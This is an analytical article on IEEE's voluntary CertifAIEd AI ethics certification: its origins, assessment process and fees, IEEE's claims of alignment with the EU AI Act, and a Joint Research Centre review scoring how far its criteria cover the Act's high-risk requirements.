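# IEEE CertifAIEd and the EU AI Act: what the certification claims and what it counts for in law

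## What is IEEE CertifAIEd, and what does the EU AI Act ask of high-risk systems?

IEEE CertifAIEd is a voluntary certification programme for the ethics of AI systems. It belongs to the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), the standards-writing arm of IEEE, a worldwide professional organisation of engineers. A company can submit an AI product for assessment against IEEE SA's criteria on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, and a product that passes may carry the CertifAIEd mark. Individuals can also earn a CertifAIEd credential.

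The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024. It bans some uses of AI and will require the makers of "high-risk" systems to show that those systems meet a list of requirements before they go on sale in the European Union. IEEE SA presents CertifAIEd as aligned with the Act and as preparation for it, so a developer could easily take the certificate for a step in the legal procedure.

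### From ECPAIS to CertifAIEd

The programme is older than the Act. IEEE announced it on 1 October 2018 as the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS). Its founding members included the consultancy Accenture, the City of Vienna and Finland's Ministry of Finance. The plan was to define a series of marks for AI products, beginning with transparency, accountability and the reduction of algorithmic bias. IEEE still describes the process behind the programme as open to stakeholders worldwide, though in 2018 it required participants to be corporate members of IEEE SA.

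This work produced three sets of criteria, or suites, one for each subject. *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023), a review for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, dates all three to December 2019. The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act sixteen months later, in April 2021, so the people who wrote the criteria had no text of the Act to work from. A privacy suite followed. By November 2021 IEEE SA was offering all four suites under the name CertifAIEd, as part of its own conformity assessment programme (ICAP), and IEEE (2021) announced Vienna as the first city to earn the mark.

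The transparency suite covers the values built into a system's design and how openly its makers disclose their choices. The accountability suite is based on the premise that people and organisations remain responsible for what a system does, even when it learns and acts on its own. The bias suite covers preventing systematic errors that produce unfair outcomes, and the privacy suite covers respect for the private life and public identity of individuals and groups.

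TÜV SÜD, a German testing company that certifies products under the scheme, gives a different account of where the criteria came from. It says they derive from IEEE 7000-2021, a standard on handling ethical concerns during system design. That seems unlikely for the three original suites, which are eighteen months older than the published standard, although earlier drafts of the standard may have influenced them.

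### How a product gets the mark

The certification process has four phases. In the first, an enquiry, the company meets one or more IEEE Authorized Assessors. IEEE lists these assessors in a public directory in two grades, Assessor and Lead Assessor. According to IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification*, a short process sheet, the company and assessors discuss the company's goals, timeframe, budget and staffing, identify the product, and describe its concept of operations, meaning how it works in the setting where people will use it. They then agree on the scope, which determines what the assessor will examine and what the certificate will cover.

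The next step is ethical profiling, which largely determines how much work lies ahead. The assessor and the developers go through 26 ethical values, including dignity, trust, fairness and the avoidance of discrimination. For each value, they consider concrete situations in which the system might undermine or support it, and judge how likely and how severe the effect would be. This produces an Ethical Risk and Reward Profile, which the assessor uses to work out which of the four suites apply. IEEE tells developers that higher-risk systems typically face several suites, while lower-risk ones might face only some of them. The mark therefore attests to different things on different products, since one system may have met all four suites and another only one.

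In the assessment phase, the assessor gives the company the applicable criteria, and the company gathers evidence that its product meets each one. Almost any record can be used as evidence, such as architecture diagrams, screenshots, meeting minutes, strategy papers or organisational charts. The assessor also acts partly as a coach, explaining what each criterion requires and commenting on the evidence as it comes in. The company then uses an IEEE template to compile the Case for Ethics. In this document, the company makes a single claim, that the system and its use are ethically sound, and supports it with evidence for every applicable criterion.

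In the last phase, a different person, an IEEE Authorized Certifier, independently reviews the Case for Ethics and its accompanying material, then writes an Assessment Report with comments on each criterion. If satisfied, the certifier issues the certificate, grants the mark and adds the product to a public registry. According to IEEE, the certifier works from documents the company has supplied. I expect the quality of a certificate to depend on those documents and on the assessor's willingness to press for more.

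A pilot at Wiener Stadtwerke, Vienna's city-owned utility group, illustrates the scale of an assessment. Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist there, described it for IEEE. The group's energy supplier received more than 1,000 customer emails a day. The system under assessment sorted them into about 15 categories, and a member of staff then read and answered each one. Five IEEE experts rated how likely the system was to undermine each of the 26 values and classed it as low risk. They chose accountability as the relevant suite and, because the risk was low, applied only part of it. That part still contained 43 criteria, ranging from error analysis and the handling of false positives to human authority and autonomy. The Case for Ethics ran to 150 pages.

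That is a lot of documentation for a mail sorter, and a system assessed against several suites would presumably need much more. The pilot also shows how narrow a certificate can be, since the experts did not assess this system against the transparency, bias or privacy suites. The process seems to have changed since the pilot, when members of the panel that had rated the risks also supplied the feedback in the final report. The current process brings in a separate certifier at that point.

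The applicant pays for certification. The full process has no list price, and IEEE describes both its cost and its duration as "size and scope dependent". For example, TÜV SÜD's first CertifAIEd certificate, for the Austrian customs software company Digicust, took roughly a year and was completed in summer 2024.

### The mark, the credential and the licence

IEEE SA sells several other things under the CertifAIEd name, and two of them are easy to mistake for the product mark.

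IEEE awards the professional credential to individuals. It asks applicants for at least a year of work experience with AI, and they must then take a course and pass an exam. The credential lasts three years and can then be renewed. It is evidence that the holder can apply IEEE SA's framework, but not evidence about the products of the holder's employer.

The "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" licence, new in 2026, is the more confusing of the two because it does lead to a logo and a registry entry for a product. To get the licence, someone who already holds the professional credential takes a further master-level course, becomes a Lead Assessor and pays an annual fee. The licence holder may assess a product and submit the result, on the company's behalf, to a registry of assessed products. The published steps do not include a separate certifier. IEEE calls the result a basic review and states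 that these assessments "do not meet the requirements of an IEEE CertifAIEd Certification product". A company can later move up to full certification.

Current fees, in US dollars:

| Offer | Who holds it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Product certification (the mark) | A company, for a particular product | Depends on size and scope; a one-time $2,999 for a product moving up from "Assessed with", minus the listing fee |
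| Professional certification | A person, for three years | Certificate and exam: $499 for IEEE members, $649 for others. Self-study course: $699 or $799. Repeat exam: $299 |
| "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" | A licensed Lead Assessor, who assesses companies' products | $999 a year for the licence, which the assessor pays; $499 a year for each product listing, which the company pays |

The professional credential, including the self-study course, costs $1,198 for IEEE members and $1,448 for non-members. Training partners set their own prices for live courses.

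### What the AI Act asks of a high-risk system

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act prohibits nine practices at the highest level, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. High-risk systems come next and carry the main product requirements. The third level carries limited disclosure duties, such as marking AI-generated content. The Act places few or no demands on all other systems.

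A system is high-risk under the Act if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, exam scoring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. It is also high-risk if it is a safety part of a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery, the Commission's example. The risk profile in a CertifAIEd assessment does not affect this legal classification. A CV-sorting tool would still be high-risk in law even if an assessor found that it posed little threat to any of the 26 values. Vienna's mail sorter does not resemble anything in Annex III, so the Act's high-risk requirements probably would not have applied to it.

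Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself.

- Article 9 requires risk management, as a repeated process across the system's whole life.
- Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data, and includes the detection and correction of bias.
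- Article 11 requires technical documentation from which an authority can judge whether the system complies.
- Article 12 covers record-keeping, which in practice means that the system automatically logs events while it runs.
- Article 13 concerns transparency towards the organisations that use the system, including instructions for use.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively.
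- Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 17 also requires the provider to run a quality management system, a documented set of policies and procedures for keeping its high-risk AI systems in line with the Act. Smaller providers can use a simpler quality management system, but the level of protection must not drop.

These articles set out what a provider must achieve and mostly leave the technical means open. Soler Garrido and colleagues explain that EU product law fills that gap with standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat the requirements the standard covers as met unless someone shows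 otherwise.

Conformity assessment is the legally required check, before sale or use, that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The name of IEEE SA's Conformity Assessment Program (ICAP) includes the same term, but without this legal meaning. Some high-risk systems need a notified body for the check, an independent assessor that a member state has designated to carry out these assessments under EU law. The provider uses the CE marking to declare that the product meets the applicable EU law.

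### When the requirements apply

No provider has to meet the high-risk requirements yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the Official Journal published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them. The requirements now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to AI in the regulated products of Annex I from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. For machinery, the Commission is to write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, also to apply by 2 August 2028.

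The reason given in the recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, is that standards were slow to be prepared and national authorities and conformity assessment frameworks were slow to be set up, which together made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, arrived only in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

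IEEE's guide for developers describes the Act as "effective August 2025", which is misleading for anyone planning around the high-risk rules. The rules that began to apply that month were those on general-purpose AI models, notified bodies, governance and most penalties.

If a provider lawfully places a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the requirements apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The same exemption covers further units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

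## What has IEEE SA said about CertifAIEd and the AI Act?

IEEE SA linked CertifAIEd to the AI Act while the Act was still a proposal. On a February 2022 slide, Neppel (2022), of IEEE, listed as one benefit of certification that a company could "demonstrate implementation towards the proposed EU AI regulation". The wording has changed several times since then.

By May 2024, IEEE SA was describing CertifAIEd on its programme page as "compatible with upcoming regulations such as the EU AI Act". The claim ended a paragraph on the origins of the criteria, and nothing else on the page supported it. On the 2026 version of the page, *IEEE CertifAIEd™*, IEEE SA says the programme "aligns with emerging requirements, including the EU AI Act".

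ADMIN Magazine's *IEEE Offers Two AI Ethics Certifications*, an undated news item, quotes IEEE SA's announcement that product certification assesses whether an AI tool "continuously aligns with legal and regulatory principles", with the AI Act as the example. This claim is bolder than the earlier statements, which were about the programme rather than the product. Read literally, it means that someone checks each certified product against the Act's principles and keeps checking, but the certification process has no such step.

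IEEE SA's undated blog post *From Compliance to Competitive Advantage* makes a more careful claim, that the programme is "specifically designed with the intent to align with the principles" of the Act and of US federal AI rules. A programme designed with that intent could still fail to align, and a product could respect the Act's principles without meeting its requirements. Even so, the claim is hard to reconcile with the programme's history, because the three original suites are older than the Commission's proposal for the Act. IEEE SA may have had the Act in mind when it revised them, since it published a version of the transparency criteria after the proposal appeared (IEEE, 2022).

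The guide for developers, also undated, has the least hedged wording. In it, IEEE writes that CertifAIEd "aligns closely" with the Act and so lets organisations "demonstrate proactive compliance with ethical and legal expectations". This is also the guide in which IEEE gives the misleading August 2025 date, which could make a reader think a high-risk product had already missed its deadline.

IEEE says much less about the Act on its European website. As of June 2026, the product page there cites Vienna's certificate but does not mention the Act. IEEE's descriptions of the professional credential differ in a similar way. On the main site, IEEE says it developed the programme "to align with global regulations" in the EU and elsewhere, while on the European site it says only that it did so "considering the EU, UK, US, Canada, China, and other jurisdictions". So the companies most likely to be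 subject to the Act see the weaker claims. The difference could reflect legal caution, or the two sites may simply have had different writers.

### What would have to be true

These statements amount to several different claims, and some need much more support than others.

The weakest claim is that CertifAIEd is compatible with the Act in spirit. This requires only that the criteria and the Act share some concerns and do not conflict. IEEE SA supports the claim with its list of suites, which covers transparency, accountability, bias and privacy, all subjects that a reader of the Act would recognise. The claim is plausible, but it would be about as plausible for most published sets of AI ethics principles.

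Certification is useful preparation for the Act only if the evidence a company gathers for the mark is evidence it will need again for the Act, in enough detail to reuse. IEEE SA could show this with a table matching each criterion to the article it helps to satisfy, but no such table appears on the 2024 or 2026 programme pages, on the product page or in either blog post. IEEE SA instead offers a general roadmap, in which a company looks for gaps, tightens its bias testing and expands its documentation "for audit readiness". These steps are sensible before any audit. The professional course has a better claim to be useful preparation, since IEEE promises that students will learn about laws such as the AI Act and how to address them.

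IEEE SA also doesn't warn in those pages and posts that a certified product may still not comply with the Act. In *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program*, it does warn buyers that the cheaper "Assessed with" review does not meet the requirements for full certification. A similar sentence about full certification and the Act would clear up most of the confusion.

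IEEE SA also presents the mark as something to show to regulators. On its product page, it says the programme demonstrates "compliance with regulatory mandates", but it does not name a mandate. For the mark to work as evidence, the file behind it would have to contain the information an authority asks for, and the authority would have to give some weight to an assessment made under private criteria. The company has partial control over the first condition, since a long, well-organised file on how a system works is useful during an inspection. On the second, IEEE SA names no authority that has accepted a certificate in place of its own checks.

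A flyer that IEEE was circulating by July 2024 listed "reduce liability" among the benefits, on the grounds that certification shows the organisation took "proactive measures in case there is an unforeseen event". Neppel had made a similar point in 2022 with the phrase "demonstrates duty of care". The argument is reasonable, since a company accused of negligence would rather have a record of careful work than no record. But it depends on a court treating the certificate as evidence of care, and IEEE SA cites no statute or judgment that says a court would. The record could also hurt the company. Ethical profiling produces a written list of ways the product might cause harm, and a claimant could use that list as evidence if one of those harms occurred.

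In the competitive-advantage post, IEEE SA also says that certification brings "lower premiums for AI-related coverage", but it doesn't name any insurer that offers the discount.

The strongest claim in the same post is of "greater access to regulated and restricted markets". This could be true commercially if buyers write an ethics certificate into their tenders, and much of the post is about answering such tenders faster. For high-risk systems in the EU, the claim would also need to be true in law, which the post itself gives reason to doubt. It says the Act requires these systems to "undergo strict assessments and obtain CE marking before deployment", but never says that CertifAIEd provides either.

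TÜV SÜD, which issues CertifAIEd certificates, describes the certification differently. When it certified Digicust's customs software in 2024, TÜV SÜD's head of AI quality, Philipp Coution, called the certification voluntary and said that it "goes beyond the requirements imposed by law". On that description, the certification is additional to legal compliance, which the company must still handle separately.

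### Joint Specification V1.0 and the AI Trust label

IEEE SA's most developed European project is a separate specification that builds on CertifAIEd. *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0* (2024), a release published on 21 November, presents a common method for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy. IEEE SA's partners were VDE, the German association for electrical engineering and information technology; Positive AI, a French association with its own framework for responsible AI; and IRT SystemX, a French research institute that coordinates the Confiance.ai programme. The specification combines CertifAIEd with Positive AI's framework and the existing VDE SPEC 90012. The partners complained that Europe had too many competing frameworks for trustworthy AI, and they wanted to merge some of them.

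The method grades a system on six principles: human control, robustness and safety, privacy and data handling, transparency, fairness to different groups, and effects on society and the environment. It also accounts for how the principles affect one another. A CertifAIEd certificate shows that a product passed, whereas grades would let a buyer compare two products. The partners planned to put the grades on an "AI Trust label". Grades fit less well with the Act, under which a high-risk system either meets the requirements or may not go on sale. It is not obvious what a regulator could conclude from a middling grade for robustness.

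IEEE SA says that the partners designed the specification to "follow the recommendations of the 2024 EU AI Act". The Act's articles impose duties, and the closest thing to recommendations in it is recital 27, which repeats seven non-binding ethical principles that a Commission expert group drew up in 2019. The specification's six principles match six of those almost word for word. The one left out is accountability, the subject of the only suite that IEEE's experts applied in Vienna. This is a more specific link to the Act's text than IEEE SA gives for CertifAIEd itself, but it is to the preamble, not to the requirements for high-risk systems.

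Ravi Subramaniam, a senior director at IEEE SA, also said in the release that MISSION KI, a German national initiative on AI and the data economy, had used the specification in developing its own AI quality and testing standards. Using the specification in this way falls short of adopting it.

The partners gave the specification to IEEE to turn into a formal standard, under a project called P8000. In September 2025 IEEE SA's Standards Board approved a modified authorisation for P8000.1, the standard on assessing trustworthiness. IEEE SA's *Standard for a Method to Assess the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence* describes the project at that stage as a method for grading systems on key principles. According to IEEE SA's *IEEE 8000 Working Group*, the group approved the first version of a draft on 22 April 2026. A new authorisation on 4 June changed "a Method" in the title to "a Method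 and Criteria" and widened the scope to include human oversight, robustness and safety, and to cover single components as well as complete systems. In July 2026 IEEE SA still listed P8000.1 as an active project, so it was not yet a published standard.

There is less evidence of the AI Trust label. In 2024 IEEE SA said it wanted to lead in spreading the label by expanding CertifAIEd, and it invited companies and policymakers to help develop it. CertifAIEd expanded in 2026 with the "Assessed with" licence and a programme for children's products, but neither is the AI Trust label. The 2026 menu of IEEE SA's website does not list the label among its certification programmes either. IEEE SA had probably not launched the label by then, though one of the partners could be working on it separately.

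### What Vienna had certified

Vienna is IEEE's standard example of the mark in use. The certificate covers one piece of software, the email sorter at the city-owned utility Wiener Stadtwerke, though the headline of IEEE's 2021 release sounds like a judgement on Vienna's use of AI in general. It describes the city as the first worldwide "to certify responsible and sustainable AI Ethics implementation". According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the utility had tried several AI pilots and picked this one for a thorough ethical evaluation. IEEE calls the exercise a proof of concept.

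In slides for a government forum, published by Digital Austria (2022), Dietmar Schabus divided the assessment's accountability criteria into mostly technical and mostly organisational ones. The criteria included hyperparameter tuning (choosing the settings that control how a model learns) and avoiding "inaction, delay and indifference". The experts did not apply the privacy suite.

That makes some of the publicity misleading. In the competitive-advantage post, IEEE SA uses Vienna as a case study and says the city sought certification because "data security and data protection must be at the forefront when using AI". Wiener Stadtwerke tells its customers that the purpose of ECPAIS, the programme's earlier name, "is to ensure transparency, privacy and more". Both statements may be true of the programme's aims, and the accountability criteria may cover some data handling. But a reader of either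 statement would reasonably assume that the assessors had examined the system for privacy, and they had not assessed it against the suite written for privacy.

The Vienna case also gives little evidence of how the mark would work for a high-risk product, because it does not appear to fall under Annex III. The closest entries there are safety components in the supply of electricity, gas or heating, and systems that assess emergency calls. Digicust's software automates customs paperwork for companies, which does not look like an Annex III use either.

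### How many people and products

In November 2024 IEEE SA counted 167 Authorized Assessors in 28 countries. To become one at that time, candidates took a course of four or five days, passed an exam and submitted a "Case for Competence" for IEEE to evaluate. Organisations could also qualify, and IEEE SA's *LG AI Research's 2025 Ethical Priorities* records LG's AI laboratory as the first in Korea to do so, in 2024.

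There is no comparable figure for late 2026, because IEEE SA has since reorganised its credentials. Its register of certified professionals had about 240 entries in November 2026, including at least two duplicates. The register lists people who hold the professional credential, most of whom are not shown as assessors. Only 19 entries have a "Yes" for any further qualification, such as lead assessor or licensed assessor. The programme has clearly kept training people, but these figures do not show that the number of assessors grew from 167 to 240.

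IEEE SA keeps a public registry of certified products, but IEEE gives no total on the product page that links to it or in the 2024 release where it gives the number of assessors. In May 2024 IEEE SA said the programme was in a "ramp up stage" and that it was still building a pool of trainers and assessors to meet demand. It expected partner firms to eventually license its materials and sell assessments at their own prices. Five years after Vienna received its certificate, IEEE still uses it as the main example on its European site, which suggests it has few well-known customers to choose from.

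The newest CertifAIEd programme is Responsible AI for Children, a product certification. IEEE SA announced the programme's first certificate on 14 October 2026, for an education platform from Greece's National Centre for Scientific Research. The programme's leaflet, IEEE SA's *Responsible AI for Children* (2026), does not mention the AI Act. It bases the programme on IEEE 2089, on age-appropriate design, and IEEE 7000, and notes that UNICEF's guidance on AI and children refers to IEEE's work. The opening of the German release, IEEE SA's *Verantwortungsvolle KI für Kinder* (2026), mentions regulators who want tools they can trust but does not name the Act either.

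It is strange that IEEE SA stops discussing the AI Act here, because education is one of the areas listed in Annex III. A learning platform that scores pupils' work or steers what they learn next could well be high-risk, unlike Vienna's mail sorter. The children's assessment also has headings for risk analysis, verification and validation, and monitoring after release, which all have counterparts in the Act.

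## How much of the AI Act do the CertifAIEd criteria cover?

The closest thing to a public comparison of the criteria with the Act is a January 2023 review by Soler Garrido and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre. They compared eight IEEE documents with the Commission's proposal for the Act. Three of the eight were the ECPAIS suites on accountability, transparency and bias, which CertifAIEd uses. They found that these suites touch on almost all the proposal's requirements for high-risk systems but cover none of them fully.

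The report was written to help the people who draft European standards decide which IEEE material was worth reusing. It did not test whether a certified product would comply with the law. It includes the usual disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's opinion, so it is not an official endorsement or rejection.

Two reviewers separately read each document and answered the same questionnaire, then met to agree on a verdict. The questionnaire covered the Act's requirements paragraph by paragraph, as well as general qualities such as whether a provider could use the document in practice and how easily someone could check compliance with it. For each article that a document mainly addressed, the pair agreed on a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the document covers the whole article in the ideal amount of detail.

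The score is roughly breadth multiplied by depth. A suite that covered three quarters of an article's paragraphs in half the necessary detail would score about 0.38. All twenty scores for the three suites can be reproduced by multiplying quarters in this way, so the reviewers may have rated breadth and depth in steps of a quarter, though they don't say so.

### The scores

| Requirement in the draft Act | Accountability | Transparency | Bias | Best of the three |
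|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Data governance (Article 10) | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Transparency to users (Article 13) | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | 0.25 | 0.25 | not scored | 0.25 |
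| Quality management (Article 17) | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Human oversight is the only requirement on which any suite scores above 0.5. Data governance and Article 15 score lowest, at 0.25 each. Each score is breadth multiplied by depth, so it looks lower than an ordinary percentage would. A score of 0.56, for example, could mean three quarters of the breadth at three quarters of the depth. No single document among the eight from IEEE scored higher than 0.75 on any article.

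The scores in each row can't be added up to find what a product certified under all three suites would cover, because the suites overlap. All three have a section on describing clearly how the system operates, for example, and the reviewers found relevant material there each time. For human oversight the sum is 1.19, which is more than complete coverage. Three suites together must cover at least as much as the highest-scoring one, but the scores don't show how much more.

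Soler Garrido and colleagues warn readers not to rely on the scores alone. One reason is that the Act has no single article on bias, but bias matters to most of the requirements, so a useful document on bias can receive several low scores. The reviewers also scored each suite only on the requirements it mainly addressed, so the gap in the table means that the bias suite has little on Article 15, not that they scored its coverage as zero. They commented on Article 11, which covers technical documentation, but did not score any suite on it.

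### What the reviewers liked and disliked

About half of the accountability criteria either did not apply directly to the Act's requirements or seemed repetitive, abstract or unspecific to the reviewers. The useful half is strongest on human oversight. A company has to produce evidence that its staff understand which decisions the system automates, and that the system has thresholds at which a person must step in. This is close to the aim of Article 14. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns that article into practical checks, including whether a human operator can take control at any time and whether supervisors can intervene.

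Only a small part of the transparency suite was relevant to the Act. Its useful parts included sampling and recording a system's inputs and outputs, and keeping records that nobody can alter. But the suite had little or nothing on explainability, meaning methods for showing why a model produced a given output. The reviewers thought this gap understandable in a text from 2019 and said the criteria might need updating.

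The bias suite has a more surprising weakness in its handling of data. It does well on the context in which people will use a system: who the system affects, which biases the company has identified, and how tests should allow for cultural and legal differences. But the reviewers called its provisions on training data superficial, even though much bias starts there. It also gives little guidance on which measure of bias to use or how much bias should trigger an intervention. An assessor using the suite on a CV-sorting tool would learn a lot about the company's policies on bias, but would have less to go on in judging whether the training data under-represent older applicants, which is the kind of question Article 10 is largely about.

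Scoring was a problem in all three suites. The transparency criteria used words like "appropriate" and "adequate" without defining them, and assessors had little guidance on how to assign marks, so the result could depend heavily on the assessor. That is tolerable in a voluntary scheme that also serves as coaching, but it would matter more in a legal check, where equally good systems should get the same result.

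The reviewers did find that the evidence a company gathers for the suites fits the documentation and quality management that the Act requires. Design specifications, manuals, test reports and incident records are useful for both. They concluded that a well-chosen subset of the criteria "could form a basis" for assessing high-risk systems. Someone would first have to pick out the relevant criteria, make the evidence more objective, and align the result with European standards that did not yet exist. IEEE SA could fairly cite this as praise for its criteria, but the reviewers were describing a new assessment that someone might build from them, not the mark a company can get today.

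### What has changed since the review

The review is nearly four years old, and the reviewers compared the 2019 suites with a proposal that Parliament and the Council were still negotiating. They did not examine the privacy suite or consider what standards for conformity assessment would need, even though certification criteria are meant for that kind of work.

CertifAIEd's present process came too late for Soler Garrido and colleagues to review in full. They describe it briefly and rather favourably, noting that assessors can recommend improvements instead of only passing or failing a product. They suggest that a future review could cover the complete certification material, but none seems to have followed.

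Later work has mostly repeated the 2023 findings or left CertifAIEd out. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) restates the Centre's favourable view of IEEE's standards on transparency and bias and recommends that IEEE expand ECPAIS, but does not score the criteria again. Buscemi and colleagues map the Act's requirements to specific controls and tests. They list ISO standards and an audit manual from the professional association ISACA among the guidance they drew on, but not CertifAIEd. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) applies another private scheme, the AI Assessment Catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, to a working AI application. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) applies the same catalogue to a system that recognises emotions in faces.

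The framework from Buscemi and colleagues helps explain the low scores on Article 15. They separate controls, such as documents and procedures put in place beforehand, from tests of how a system behaves. For robustness, they list stress testing, checks for drift in the data, and red teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weak points. CertifAIEd's published evidence lists contain more controls than tests, and a well-documented system may still fail under attack. A company can, however, include test reports in its Case for Ethics, and the 2019 suites called for some.

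IEEE has revised the suites at least once since 2019, though the revision looks modest. Its *Ontological Specification for Ethical Accountability* (2022) has the same eight main headings that the Centre's reviewers saw. Five are factors that support accountability, such as human oversight, and three are factors that undermine it, such as missing records. The main headings also match in *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency* (2022) and *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias* (2022). These publications set out only the top level of each suite. The more specific criteria are one or two levels down, so an outsider can't tell how much they have changed.

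The published material only partly resolves the complaint about scoring. Assessors score evidence from 1 to 5, and the pass mark is normally 3 but can be higher where the risk is great. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 are labelled as "meets", "sustains" and "excels" the baseline requirements, which leaves a good deal to the assessor's judgement. For human oversight, the accountability specification lists evidence such as a protocol for human intervention and a manager's signature accepting the risks of the intended use. An assessor can easily confirm that such documents exist, but it is harder to decide whether they are good enough, and the specification gives little guidance on that.

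The 2022 texts still appear to be the programme's public basis. ADMIN Magazine describes the specifications as part of the current programme, and the programme page, which IEEE SA last modified in September 2026, lists the same four subjects. The final Act came two years after these texts. IEEE had already warned in the accountability specification that a certification gradually loses its effect unless someone updates it to keep up with technology, practice and the law.

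The privacy suite might raise the totals somewhat, but nobody has scored it. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Privacy* (2022) has headings on human oversight and on accidental and malicious security breaches, which bear on Articles 14 and 15. It also covers the data and models left behind when a company retires a system. Its purpose is to protect private life, and I expect it to help more with cybersecurity than with the quality of training data, where the other three suites are weakest.

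### Profiling selects the criteria, but the Act's requirements all apply

A product's certification may cover less of the Act than the table suggests, because ethical profiling can leave out some suites. If the profile of the CV-sorting tool identified only bias as relevant, only the bias column would apply. The score for human oversight would then be 0.25 instead of 0.56, and there would be no score for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider would still have to comply with all of Articles 9 to 15, which apply to every high-risk system.

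IEEE's rules narrow this gap a little. Within a suite, a low-impact product has to meet only the smallest set of criteria, while a product likely to harm anyone's health, safety or welfare must meet them all. Many high-risk systems would presumably have to meet the whole suite. But the assessor decides which level applies, using a test that IEEE wrote without reference to Annex III, and a "high impact" rating under one suite doesn't make the other three apply. A provider preparing for the Act could try to have all four suites included in the agreed scope, which would at least avoid the worst gaps.

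The criteria and the Act also divide responsibility differently. IEEE assigns each accountability criterion to some combination of developers, integrators, operators, maintainers and regulators. The Act places most of the duties in Articles 9 to 17 on one party, the provider. The Centre's reviewers could not see why IEEE assigned the roles as it did in the 2019 version. A provider that wanted to reuse its certification file under the Act would have to check for evidence it had left out because IEEE had assigned the criterion to someone else.

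One could object that the AI Act is the wrong standard for judging CertifAIEd. IEEE describes the accountability, transparency and privacy criteria as going beyond what the law requires, and much in them supports this. Under the accountability suite, a company should let users opt out and challenge the system's decisions, and guard against "rubber stamping", where people follow the letter of an ethical requirement but ignore its spirit. The privacy suite has a heading on governments that press a company for access to its information. A company might have good reasons to care about these things even if no regulator asks about them.

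I think the reply successfully defends the programme, but not the claim that it "aligns closely" with the Act. An ethics scheme has no duty to follow Article 10. But extra coverage in one area doesn't make up for gaps in another. A provider with an excellent opt-out procedure, for example, has still not shown that its training data are suitable.

It can also be argued that because the Act is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as safety, a case-by-case look at values gets closer to its purpose than a technical checklist can. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Gornet and Maxwell (2024) argue that technical standards can't certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and a court has to decide them. Ethical profiling does consider context, but an IEEE assessor, like a standards committee, isn't a court.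 If Gornet and Maxwell are right, the mark can't settle questions of rights either.

### What became of IEEE 7000, 7001 and 7003

The Centre most firmly recommended three IEEE standards, which are separate from the CertifAIEd criteria. The reviewers wanted European standardisers to draw on IEEE 7000, a process for ethical design, when writing about risk management. They recommended P7001, then a draft on the transparency of autonomous systems, for record-keeping and human oversight, and P7003, then a draft on algorithmic bias, for requirements on bias throughout the Act.

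These standards are narrower than the suites but mostly cover their topics in more depth. P7001 scored 0.75 on record-keeping, P7003 scored 0.60 on data governance, and IEEE 7000 scored 0.56 on risk management, each well above the best suite's score. The suites scored higher than every standard in the review on human oversight, transparency to users and quality management.

None of the three was ready for European use as it stood. IEEE 7000 is neutral about which values a company designs for, so a company could follow it without prioritising health, safety and fundamental rights, which the Act prioritises. It also barely covers the period after a product goes on sale. The upper levels of P7001 called for explanations of a system's decisions that research could not yet reliably provide, and P7003 was unfinished. CEN and CENELEC have agreements with the international bodies ISO and IEC that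 make it easier to adopt their texts, but in 2023 a similar arrangement with IEEE was only a possibility. IEEE 7000 had the best prospects because ISO and IEC were already adopting it.

So far the advice has had no visible result in law. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues, 2024) set out what the coming standards should look like. By then the drafting was running late, which the Joint Research Centre attributed partly to the difficulty of agreeing on what new standards the Act needed and what each should cover. In 2025, *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* still listed the use of IEEE 7003 in legislation as a goal for IEEE. The first harmonised standard deals with quality management, for which the Centre had recommended none of the three.

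IEEE's material would be most useful for the forthcoming standards on risk management, record-keeping and bias, and those standards may yet borrow from it. That would help a CertifAIEd applicant only indirectly, since the certification rests on the criteria suites, and IEEE labels the accountability specification "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD".

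## Does a CertifAIEd mark count in AI Act conformity assessment?

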